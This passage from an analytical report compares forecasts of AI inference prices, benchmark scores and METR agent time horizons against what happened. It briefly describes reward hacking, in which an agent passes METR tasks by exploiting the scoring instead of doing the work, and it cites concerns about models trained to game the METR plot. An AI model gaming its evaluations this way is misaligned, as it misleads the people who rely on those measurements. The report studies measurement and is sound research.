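Zhu also found that the decline came in steps, when new models arrived. Half of it occurred in two months, February and September 2025, and there was none from January to July 2026. A forecaster who fitted only those seven months would have predicted flat prices just as OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Zhu warns against using the measured rate to forecast later months.

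By October, public indexes of token prices had tumbled, as Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication*.

### Why the fastest declines have the shortest histories

Epoch AI's 900-fold rate is for the fall in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. It is based on four prices spread over seven months of 2024: $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12. The last is for Phi 4, a small Microsoft model. Without Phi 4, the next two record prices in Epoch AI's data would have given a rate of about 150-fold a year.

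Prices in that series were typically about twice or half the value on the fitted line. Over seven months, that much scatter gives the yearly rate a standard error of a factor of 4.6. The same scatter in Epoch AI's longest series, which covers almost three years, would give a standard error of a factor of 1.3.

Picking the fastest of many trends makes the problem worse. The highest of 21 independent estimates is usually almost two standard errors above the average. If every series had a true rate of 50-fold and were as short as the GPT-4o one, chance alone would push the highest estimate to around 900-fold. Most of the series were longer and many shared the same models, so chance probably explains only part of the spread.

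There is also reason to expect prices to fall steeply at first. METR (2026) defines the cost of a fixed score as the least an agent must spend to reach it, so each series starts with the first model to succeed, which is often large and expensive. *The Price of Progress* found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Much of a steep early decline may come from replacing that first model with smaller ones, which developers can't keep doing indefinitely.

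Damping an estimated decline of 900-fold a year towards zero does little to correct it. The usual adjustment for a badly measured slope would keep about 95% of the slope on a logarithmic scale, lowering the estimate only to about 640-fold, because even a poorly measured decline this fast is far from zero. Averaging the 900-fold estimate with the 50-fold median on a logarithmic scale gives about 210-fold. This is close to what Armstrong, Green and Graefe recommend, which is to average a trend with those of similar series.

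Even a typical rate can mislead if it is measured over a brief period. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a forecast based on the 200-fold median would put the price 15 times too low after one year.

### A backtest of the three rules

Epoch AI's longest series tracks the price of matching GPT-3's score of 43.9% on MMLU. It starts at $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and reaches $0.20 on 1 December 2023. The five record prices up to then imply a 19-fold fall per year. A second series, for GPT-4's score of 86%, starts at $37.50 in March 2023 and reaches $2.19 on 23 May 2024. Its first four prices imply a 7-fold fall per year.

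Each forecast in the table extends a price series from its latest price to early February 2025. The breakpoint-aware rule uses only the last three prices, a crude way to allow for a recent change. The damping parameters are yearly.

| Rule | GPT-3 level, 14 months ahead | Error | GPT-4 level, 8 months ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $0.006 | 12 times too low | $0.56 | 3 times too high |
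| Latest three prices | $0.005 | 14 times too low | $0.36 | 2 times too high |
| Damped, φ = 0.9 | $0.007 | 9 times too low | $0.59 | 3 times too high |
| Damped, φ = 0.5 | $0.018 | 4 times too low | $0.74 | 4 times too high |
| No change | $0.20 | 3 times too high | $2.19 | 12 times too high |
| Actual price | $0.07 | | $0.18 | |

The rules rank in almost exactly the opposite order on the two series. At GPT-3's level the price decline slowed sharply, so more damping gave better forecasts, and forecasting no change beat every other rule. At GPT-4's level the decline sped up to about 34-fold a year, and any damping made the forecast worse. Averaged over both series, φ = 0.5 missed by 2.0 doublings and the straight line by 2.6. That slightly favours heavy damping, but two overlapping series are far too few to choose a value of φ.

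Model size helps explain the difference. By December 2023 the cheapest model at GPT-3's level was Llama 2-7B, which has only about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). There was little room to shrink it further, and the cheapest model in October 2024 was about the same size. At GPT-4's level, the cheapest model in May 2024 was Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger of Google's two models, and the next to set a record low price was a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. A forecaster who knew this could have damped the first trend and left the second undamped, much as an analyst using rule-based forecasting would have done. Prices up to each forecast date would not have suggested this choice, because the GPT-3 series had been falling faster.

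### Margins and the cost of hardware

A company can lower prices by cutting its profit margin only until the margin is gone. If it keeps $75 of every $100 in sales after paying to run its models, it can cut prices fourfold before it loses money on each sale, and if it keeps $50, it can cut them twofold. Suppose a price fell 100-fold in two years and lower margins accounted for a fourfold cut. Only the remaining 25-fold fall can continue, and it works out to 5-fold a year, half the measured rate of 10-fold.

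For AIME, the full trend in *The Price of Progress* implies a 136-fold fall in price over two years, but only a 22-fold fall if competition no longer lowers prices. Epoch AI had earlier considered shrinking margins as a cause and found no clear evidence of them. The venture capital firm a16z, however, argued in 2024 that open models had lowered margins because rival companies could host them cheaply. Luna's 80% price cut also looks like a response to competition. According to Woolf, a chart that OpenAI published with the cut shows that Luna at its old price would have offered less quality for the money than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. But OpenAI could also have found a cheaper way to run Luna.

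Some algorithmic savings in inference also require more training compute. Developers can train a small model for much longer than usual, or train it to imitate a large one, so that it costs less to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Further savings of this kind therefore depend on growing training budgets.

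If margins and algorithms stopped contributing, prices would fall only as fast as chips and electricity made computation cheaper. Hardware alone would lower prices about 1.4-fold a year, not far below the 1.7-fold measured for the lowest GPQA scores. A forecaster who damps a price trend should therefore damp it towards roughly that rate, not towards zero. Even 1.4-fold isn't guaranteed in the short run. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell. Sellers that rent their chips can't sustain that for long unless their models become more efficient.

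The cheapest models may already be approaching another limit, the cost of reading the question. Extending the 13-fold trend from Luna's $0.0004 gives $0.00003 per GPQA question by mid-2027. At Luna's reduced price of $0.20 per million input tokens, reading a 200-token question costs $0.00004, so the trend can continue only if the price per input token also falls. That is quite possible, and energy modellers who assumed a fixed minimum for solar costs were repeatedly wrong.

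### Almost no forecasts to score

Published price forecasts rarely name a capability level, a price and a date. For example, a16z's 2024 analysis predicted that costs would probably keep falling but that the decline might slow, and it did not quantify either prediction.

In February 2026, Epoch AI described a hypothetical AI that could first copy a complex web application for $50,000. If the fastest cost reductions continued, the same work would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. This illustration can't be checked against the record because it specified no particular task or start date. Epoch AI also said the decline might slow because models may need some minimum size for general work, and because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

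## Benchmark scores: forecasts against the record

Forecasters have made far more predictions for specific dates about benchmark scores than about inference prices. Scores also have a known maximum, so anyone fitting an S-curve to them already knows its ceiling, whereas for time horizons they would have to guess it from early data.

### Extending the odds instead of the score

Extending a score in a straight line eventually takes it past 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by converting the score *p* to log-odds and extending those in a straight line:

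log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a score p, the odds p/(1 − p) are the number of right answers for each wrong one. They are 1 at a score of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, and they have no upper limit. A straight line through the log-odds corresponds to a logistic curve through the scores, with a ceiling of 100%. The curve flattens near the ceiling without a damping parameter, because a small rise in log-odds adds nearly three times as many points at 50% as at 90%. The equation behind the ECI has the same form, so extending the ECI in a straight line also extends the log-odds of every benchmark in it in a straight line.

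The choice matters most near the top of the scale, as MMLU illustrates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. On average, the score rose about 14 points a year and the odds of a correct answer doubled each year. The table extends both trends and compares them with the scores of later OpenAI models.

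| Year | Actual score | Extending the score | Extending the log-odds | Extending the log-odds, ceiling of 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.7% | 100.6% | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| 2025 | 90.2% | 114.7% | 96.2% | 91.8% |

The log-odds forecast is much better, but it is still four to six points too high. Much of the remaining error comes from faulty questions. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% unless it was trained on the answers. With that ceiling, the forecasts miss by less than two points. A forecaster in 2023 could have estimated the share of faulty questions by checking a sample, without knowing anything about future models.

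### How a series of scores breaks

Once a test saturates, its scores no longer measure progress. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise, and companies have mostly stopped reporting the results. Converting scores to log-odds magnifies that noise. On a test with 43 problems, for example, going from 40 right answers to 41 raises the odds of a right answer by about half.

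Corrections to a benchmark can also break a series of scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of FrontierMath's problems had errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores from before and after that date come from different tests, so a jump between them may not mean that models improved.

Other benchmarks change continually. OSWorld tests whether models can carry out simple tasks on a computer. An update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web data.

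Researchers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one, which starts a new series of scores at a much lower level. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam started at 13.4%, when leading models were scoring around 90% on MMLU. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Forecasters therefore tend to have only a few results from which to measure a slope, and by the time they have more, the test may be nearly saturated.

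### The jump that forecasters missed in 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH competition mathematics problems, started a forecasting contest. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. They gave full probability distributions and competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

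Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the outcome was 68%. Both outcomes were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress on a video-recognition test was also somewhat faster than forecast. The forecasters were too optimistic about adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether image classifiers can cope with deliberately altered pictures.

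The forecasters had not damped their predictions for MATH. They expected a score of just over 50% by 2025, which implied that the odds of a correct answer would roughly double every year. Few models had been tested on MATH, so the forecasters had hardly any trend to extend.

The forecasters missed a single jump. Google's Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematical text, set a new record on the day the forecast came due. Until then the record had been about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Over the following year the record rose to 69.6%, a 2.3-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer, which is close to the pace the forecasters had expected from the start.

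Other forecasters did no better. Steinhardt thought the prediction for 2025 was too bold. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a separate forecast, and the group saw only about a 25% chance that scores on MATH would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 by combining past trends with a list of likely improvements. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that his median was slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. In July 2022 their median for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models' methods would already give 74.2%.

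### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on forecasts that 169 experts and superforecasters made between June and October 2022. In the first round, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that scores on the MATH benchmark would exceed 55% in 2024, even though Minerva had reached 50% at about the time their forecasts were due. They later raised their forecasts. The AI experts' final median forecast was 80%.

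The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by mid-2025. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
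| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters did so more. The olympiad result was the biggest surprise, but it differs from the others because a medal is a single event. To predict its date from past scores, a forecaster must also judge how hard the olympiad is compared with other tests.

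Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. This only weakly supports extending AI trends. Most of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

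### More accurate forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last two columns convert the changes to odds.

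| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast growth in odds | Actual growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 6.0-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 3.0-fold | 8.5-fold |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 4.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 33-fold | 34-fold |

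A fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, measures machine-learning research. A score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13, though the model with that score had attempted only five of the seven tasks. Some respondents predicted an average above 1.82, which the survey's background material suggested was roughly the most a human expert could reach in a week.

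GPT-4 scored 12.2% on OSWorld in April 2024, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Extending the trend from that score to the one at the end of 2024 gives 43% for the end of 2025, or about 53% if the trend is extended in log-odds. The median forecast was above both, so these forecasters didn't damp the trend, but it was still too low. Two results are a very thin basis for a trend, though.

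The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December, while the survey was open, and reported that it scored 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 points too high. The overall median fell between the two groups.

The survey listed an outdated top score of 35% on Cybench, but the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45%. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. From the correct starting point, the odds still rose 5.6-fold, so the old figure explains only part of the forecasting error.

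The uncertainty ranges were reasonable. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, depending on the benchmark. The same people did much worse on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which, unlike a benchmark score, has no ceiling. Their median forecast was about half the actual revenue, and only 58% of their ranges included it.

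AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave 25 January as the closing date. The questions cover the whole of 2026, so the organisers cannot score the answers until the year ends.

### Too high near the top

The clearest overestimates concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The odds of solving a problem rose 1.1-fold, compared with a predicted 2.2-fold.

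Some survey respondents forecast SWE-bench scores close to 90%, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. But the curve is steepest around 50%, and SWE-bench scores were already higher than that. OpenAI had also reported a score of 71.7% for o3 during the survey. Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score because it was the best of five attempts, so anyone who extrapolated from it started too high.

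Faulty problems don't fully explain the shortfall. Separate analyses put the error rate at 5–10%, which would still allow a score of 90% or more. But when Epoch AI counted every problem solved at least once by any model it had tested, the total was only 87%. To reach the median forecast of 88%, a single model would have had to solve slightly more problems than all of those models had solved between them.

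Cotra, who came third in the survey, also overestimated progress on nearly all the benchmarks except FrontierMath, as she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had registered her forecasts about a week before the o3 announcement.

### A forecast that did fade

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of surveys of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, it asked respondents to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

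Here the experts did expect progress to slow. The best models had each solved one of 15 problems, or about 7%. The forecast for 2026 implies that the odds of solving a problem would roughly double in the first year, but the forecast for 2030 implies that they would then grow only about 1.3-fold a year. Extending the first-year pace as a straight line in log-odds would have given about 80% by 2030.

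The miss is less dramatic than it looks. GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five of 15 problems, and with so few problems, a 95% interval runs from about 15% to 58%. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The organisers replace the problems regularly, and later sets could be harder. Even so, the question will resolve at 33% or more, so the median for 2026 was certainly too low.

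Forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that across all the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

### Predicting scores from compute and other measures

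Statistical models can use information that a short series of scores lacks, such as training compute. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, tested whether compute predicts scores, using eleven families of models whose compute spanned five orders of magnitude. For models with ten times as much compute as those used in the fit, Owen's predictions were typically off by 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and by 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

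A tenfold increase takes about 17 months at the frontier's growth rate of fivefold a year. The test also assumes that the forecaster knows how much compute the future model will use. Averaging over many tasks helps because sudden gains on one task partly cancel out slow progress on others, but a contest on a single test such as MATH lacks this averaging.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods in a backtest on 38 language models. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. The method they chose for their own forecasts used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, and the rating to predict its score. Elo ratings are calculated from people's choices between the answers of competing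 models.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the beginning of 2026, but the actual score was 80.9%. They had warned that the forecast might be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. It was too high, by almost as much as the AI Digest survey's forecast. The similar errors from a formal model and a crowd of forecasters suggest that the last tasks left to solve on this benchmark were unusually hard.

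### Jumps, old information and damping

The largest errors came from sudden jumps in scores. Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50%, and o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Each jump came from a single new model on a test with little history, so forecasters could not have fitted it in advance, but they could have made their ranges wider. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. When scores on a new benchmark are low, giving the forecast a long upper tail is more important than making its trend line steeper.

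Old information caused several smaller errors, such as the superforecasters' first forecast for MATH, Hypermind's second forecast for MMLU and part of the miss on Cybench. Forecasters can correct such errors with little effort by checking what existing models and methods achieve.

Deliberate damping explains much less. It fits the LEAP forecast for 2030, and it may explain some of the superforecasters' low probabilities, but participants in the 2022 tournament didn't assume that technologies in general would stall. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30.

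Near the top of a benchmark, some extra caution is justified even after converting scores to log-odds, because faulty or unusually hard problems can hold scores down. Extending the ECI to the end of 2026 implied a score of about 85% on the main FrontierMath set, but Cotra expected progress to slow near saturation and lowered her forecast to about 80%. Epoch AI corrected the test in June, so the year-end score will come from a different version, and a close match would be only weak evidence that she lowered her forecast by the right amount.

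## Agent task length: forecasts against the record

Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no known maximum, so a forecaster has to choose a growth rate and decide whether to damp it (reduce it over time). In late 2025 the choice of rate mattered more than the damping. METR's full record since 2019 showed a doubling every seven months, while the newest models suggested about every four months. Estimates made during 2026 have been much closer to the faster rate, and damping the slower rate would have made its forecasts worse.

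### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures tasks by length because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). A task's length is the time it takes humans, usually the geometric mean of the times of professionals who completed it. Each agent attempts every task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

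The 50% time horizon is one point on the logistic curve that METR fits to the results. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, lists METR's first results for GPT-5 as a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points gives GPT-5 about a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many tasks are near the limit of what the agent can do.

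### From seven months to 3.6

METR's published doubling time has depended on both the years and the tasks included.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 7 months |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025, revised tasks where available | 196 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days (165 on the original tasks) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days (109 on the original tasks) |
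| November 2026 | Recent models, old and new tasks | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The new trend since 2023 was therefore steeper, even though it covered mostly the same models as the old trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

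Over 13 months, a forecast that assumes task length doubles every 131 days ends up about 1.5 times as high as one that assumes it doubles every 165 days. Revising the set of tasks could therefore change a forecast as much as a carefully chosen damping parameter does.

By spring the revised tasks were also too easy. In May, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues published the next update in November, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. That is slightly slower than the 89-day doubling time from January, but the difference is too small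 to show that progress has slowed.

### A thirteen-month test

At the end of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, about five hours. The table extrapolates that horizon, in hours, to the end of 2026 at three growth rates, with and without damping of φ = 0.95 a month. This damping is heavy, equivalent to φ = 0.54 a year.

| Rule | February 2026 | May 2026 | November 2026 | End of 2026 |
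|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling, damped | 6.3 | 7.9 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Seven-month doubling | 6.4 | 8.6 | 16 | 18 |
| Four-month doubling, damped | 7.4 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Four-month doubling | 7.7 | 13 | 40 | 48 |
| 89-day doubling, damped | 8.6 | 15 | 40 | 45 |
| 89-day doubling | 9.0 | 18 | 86 | 109 |
| Estimated time horizon | 12 | At least 16 | About 40 | |

The estimate for February is for Claude Opus 4.6, and the one for November assumes that a working week is 40 hours.

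In February every forecast was too low, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that its 95% interval included all of them. By November the forecast from the seven-month rate was too low by a factor of 2.4, and damping increased the error to a factor of 3.4. The damped forecast levels off at 33 hours, so it could never have reached a 40-hour working week. To reach 40 hours by November from the seven-month rate, a forecaster would have needed to assume that growth speeds up, with a φ of about 1.08 a month.

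The four-month rate was almost exactly right, but so was the 89-day rate with heavy damping. The outcome therefore can't show whether damping is a good rule for time horizons. A forecaster may need to damp a steep recent slope but should not damp the long-run slope.

A forecaster in November 2025 could not have used the 89-day doubling time, which METR published two months later. But Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Extending the 135-day rate from Opus 4.5 gives a task length of 33 hours for November 2026.

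Two measurement problems make the match less impressive. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on the revised tasks ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, and starting the seven-month forecast at 12.2 hours instead of five would have given 40 hours in November too. The starting figure and the November figure also come from different sets of tasks, and the last revision changed GPT-5's time horizon by more than half.

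### METR's projection and Cotra's two forecasts

METR's own 2025 extrapolation was too low for the same reason as the seven-month forecast above. When METR published its trend in March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about an hour. Doubling every 207 days from there gives three hours when Opus 4.6 came out, which is four times too low, and about eight hours by November 2026, which is five times too low. Even the shortest doubling time in the trend's 95% interval, 166 days, gives 13 hours by November. As with OpenAI's compute trend, the interval covered uncertainty about past growth but not a change in the growth rate.

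METR also projected that the time horizon would reach a working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is two doublings from 40 hours, which would take until about July 2027 at the current rate. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months, the time horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2028, before the projected range begins.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast was closer, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours, roughly where the estimate stood in November with six weeks of the year left.

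In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that the January forecast already felt "much too conservative". She put little weight on the 12-hour figure because the set of tasks was nearly saturated. She was persuaded by the model's results on the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which it had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

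The new guess was probably too high. If the time horizon was 40 hours in November and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 52 hours by the end of December. That is roughly one doubling above Cotra's January median and one doubling below 100 hours. The March correction would then have been about twice as large as needed, although a new model with an unusually high score could still change the result.

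Cotra expected further gains partly because of the trend and partly because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. People can split a month-long software project into parts and work on them separately, but a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide. If agents can complete 80-hour tasks reliably, some could manage a project while others do the parts. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well might take two months.

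Very long time horizons are also hard to define. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so a long task must be one that can't be split into separate short ones. If few month-long tasks meet this condition, a forecast of a 167-hour time horizon may be difficult to score even if agents become capable enough to reach it.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario included a curve for time horizons that grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the previous one, for example, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Such a curve is the opposite of a damped trend, and Gardner and McKenzie's warning about values of φ above 1 applies to it. METR had fitted a hyperbola, a curve of this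 type, to data on models up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better.

In 2025, the curve was well above measured time horizons. One commenter in tdo's thread read it as showing an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of the year, when GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Reaching four hours by then would have required the time horizon to double about every six weeks, three times as fast as Greenblatt measured that year.

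Other expectations of a sudden acceleration failed in the same year. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was less than a third as long. Opus 4.6, six months later, was the first model with an estimate above eight hours.

By November 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI was speeding up AI progress earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on a METR report about Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, a level that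 *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance. The forecast's error would be much smaller at the bottom of METR's range, where the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2-fold. Anthropic also had much of the evidence in METR's report redacted, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

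The forecasters then moved their dates earlier. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" arriving before 2029 at 50%. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November all of them expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

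The date still depended on the method. Extending the speed-up that staff reported from using AI gave mid-2028. The project's full model, restricted to simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. That restriction relies heavily on one uncertain measurement, and the model gave a later date when the forecasters also required a smaller speed-up in May. None of their simple extrapolations used the time horizon, so a score for the *AI 2027* curve is weak evidence of whether the new dates are right.

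### Errors in the scale

Some errors in measuring how long tasks take people shift every time horizon by a similar factor, so they barely affect the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several such errors. METR averages only successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. Accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every test.

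An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates were twice as long as they should be, while the times for short tasks were right, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 would be six hours instead of 12, and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 4.4 months instead of about three. Even after that large correction, growth would be much faster than the seven-month trend. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than measured.

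Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises unevenly with task length, with little increase between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, which is an error of this kind. The task length that leading models could handle grew from about four minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, covering most of that range. Part of the rapid growth in those years may therefore have been easy to achieve.

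The easy stretch cannot explain the rise in time horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. The horizon grew about 12-fold in slightly less than a year, and all of that growth was above the easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and rescaled the results, they got almost the same chart as METR. However, they warned that the relationship between human time and difficulty may be different for longer tasks. If the tasks METR added in November contain another easy stretch, progress would look faster than it was.

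Developers may also train their models on tasks similar to METR's. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of the time, and that most were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning problems, which AI companies were explicitly training their models to solve. If those 14 tasks alone determined the estimate, one more success would raise a time horizon like GPT-5's by about 40%, but the other tasks reduce this effect. Training on the same kinds of problem could still steepen the trend without improving performance on other work as much.

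A critique from the opposite side, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, points out that people also fail more often as tasks get longer, so requiring 50% success at every length becomes a stricter test relative to human performance. Comparing agents with human success rates instead gives faster growth in time horizons, and suggests that AI would match people at every length by roughly 2026 or 2027. But METR distrusts those human success rates, because the people attempting long tasks had little incentive to finish them.

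### Time horizons on real work

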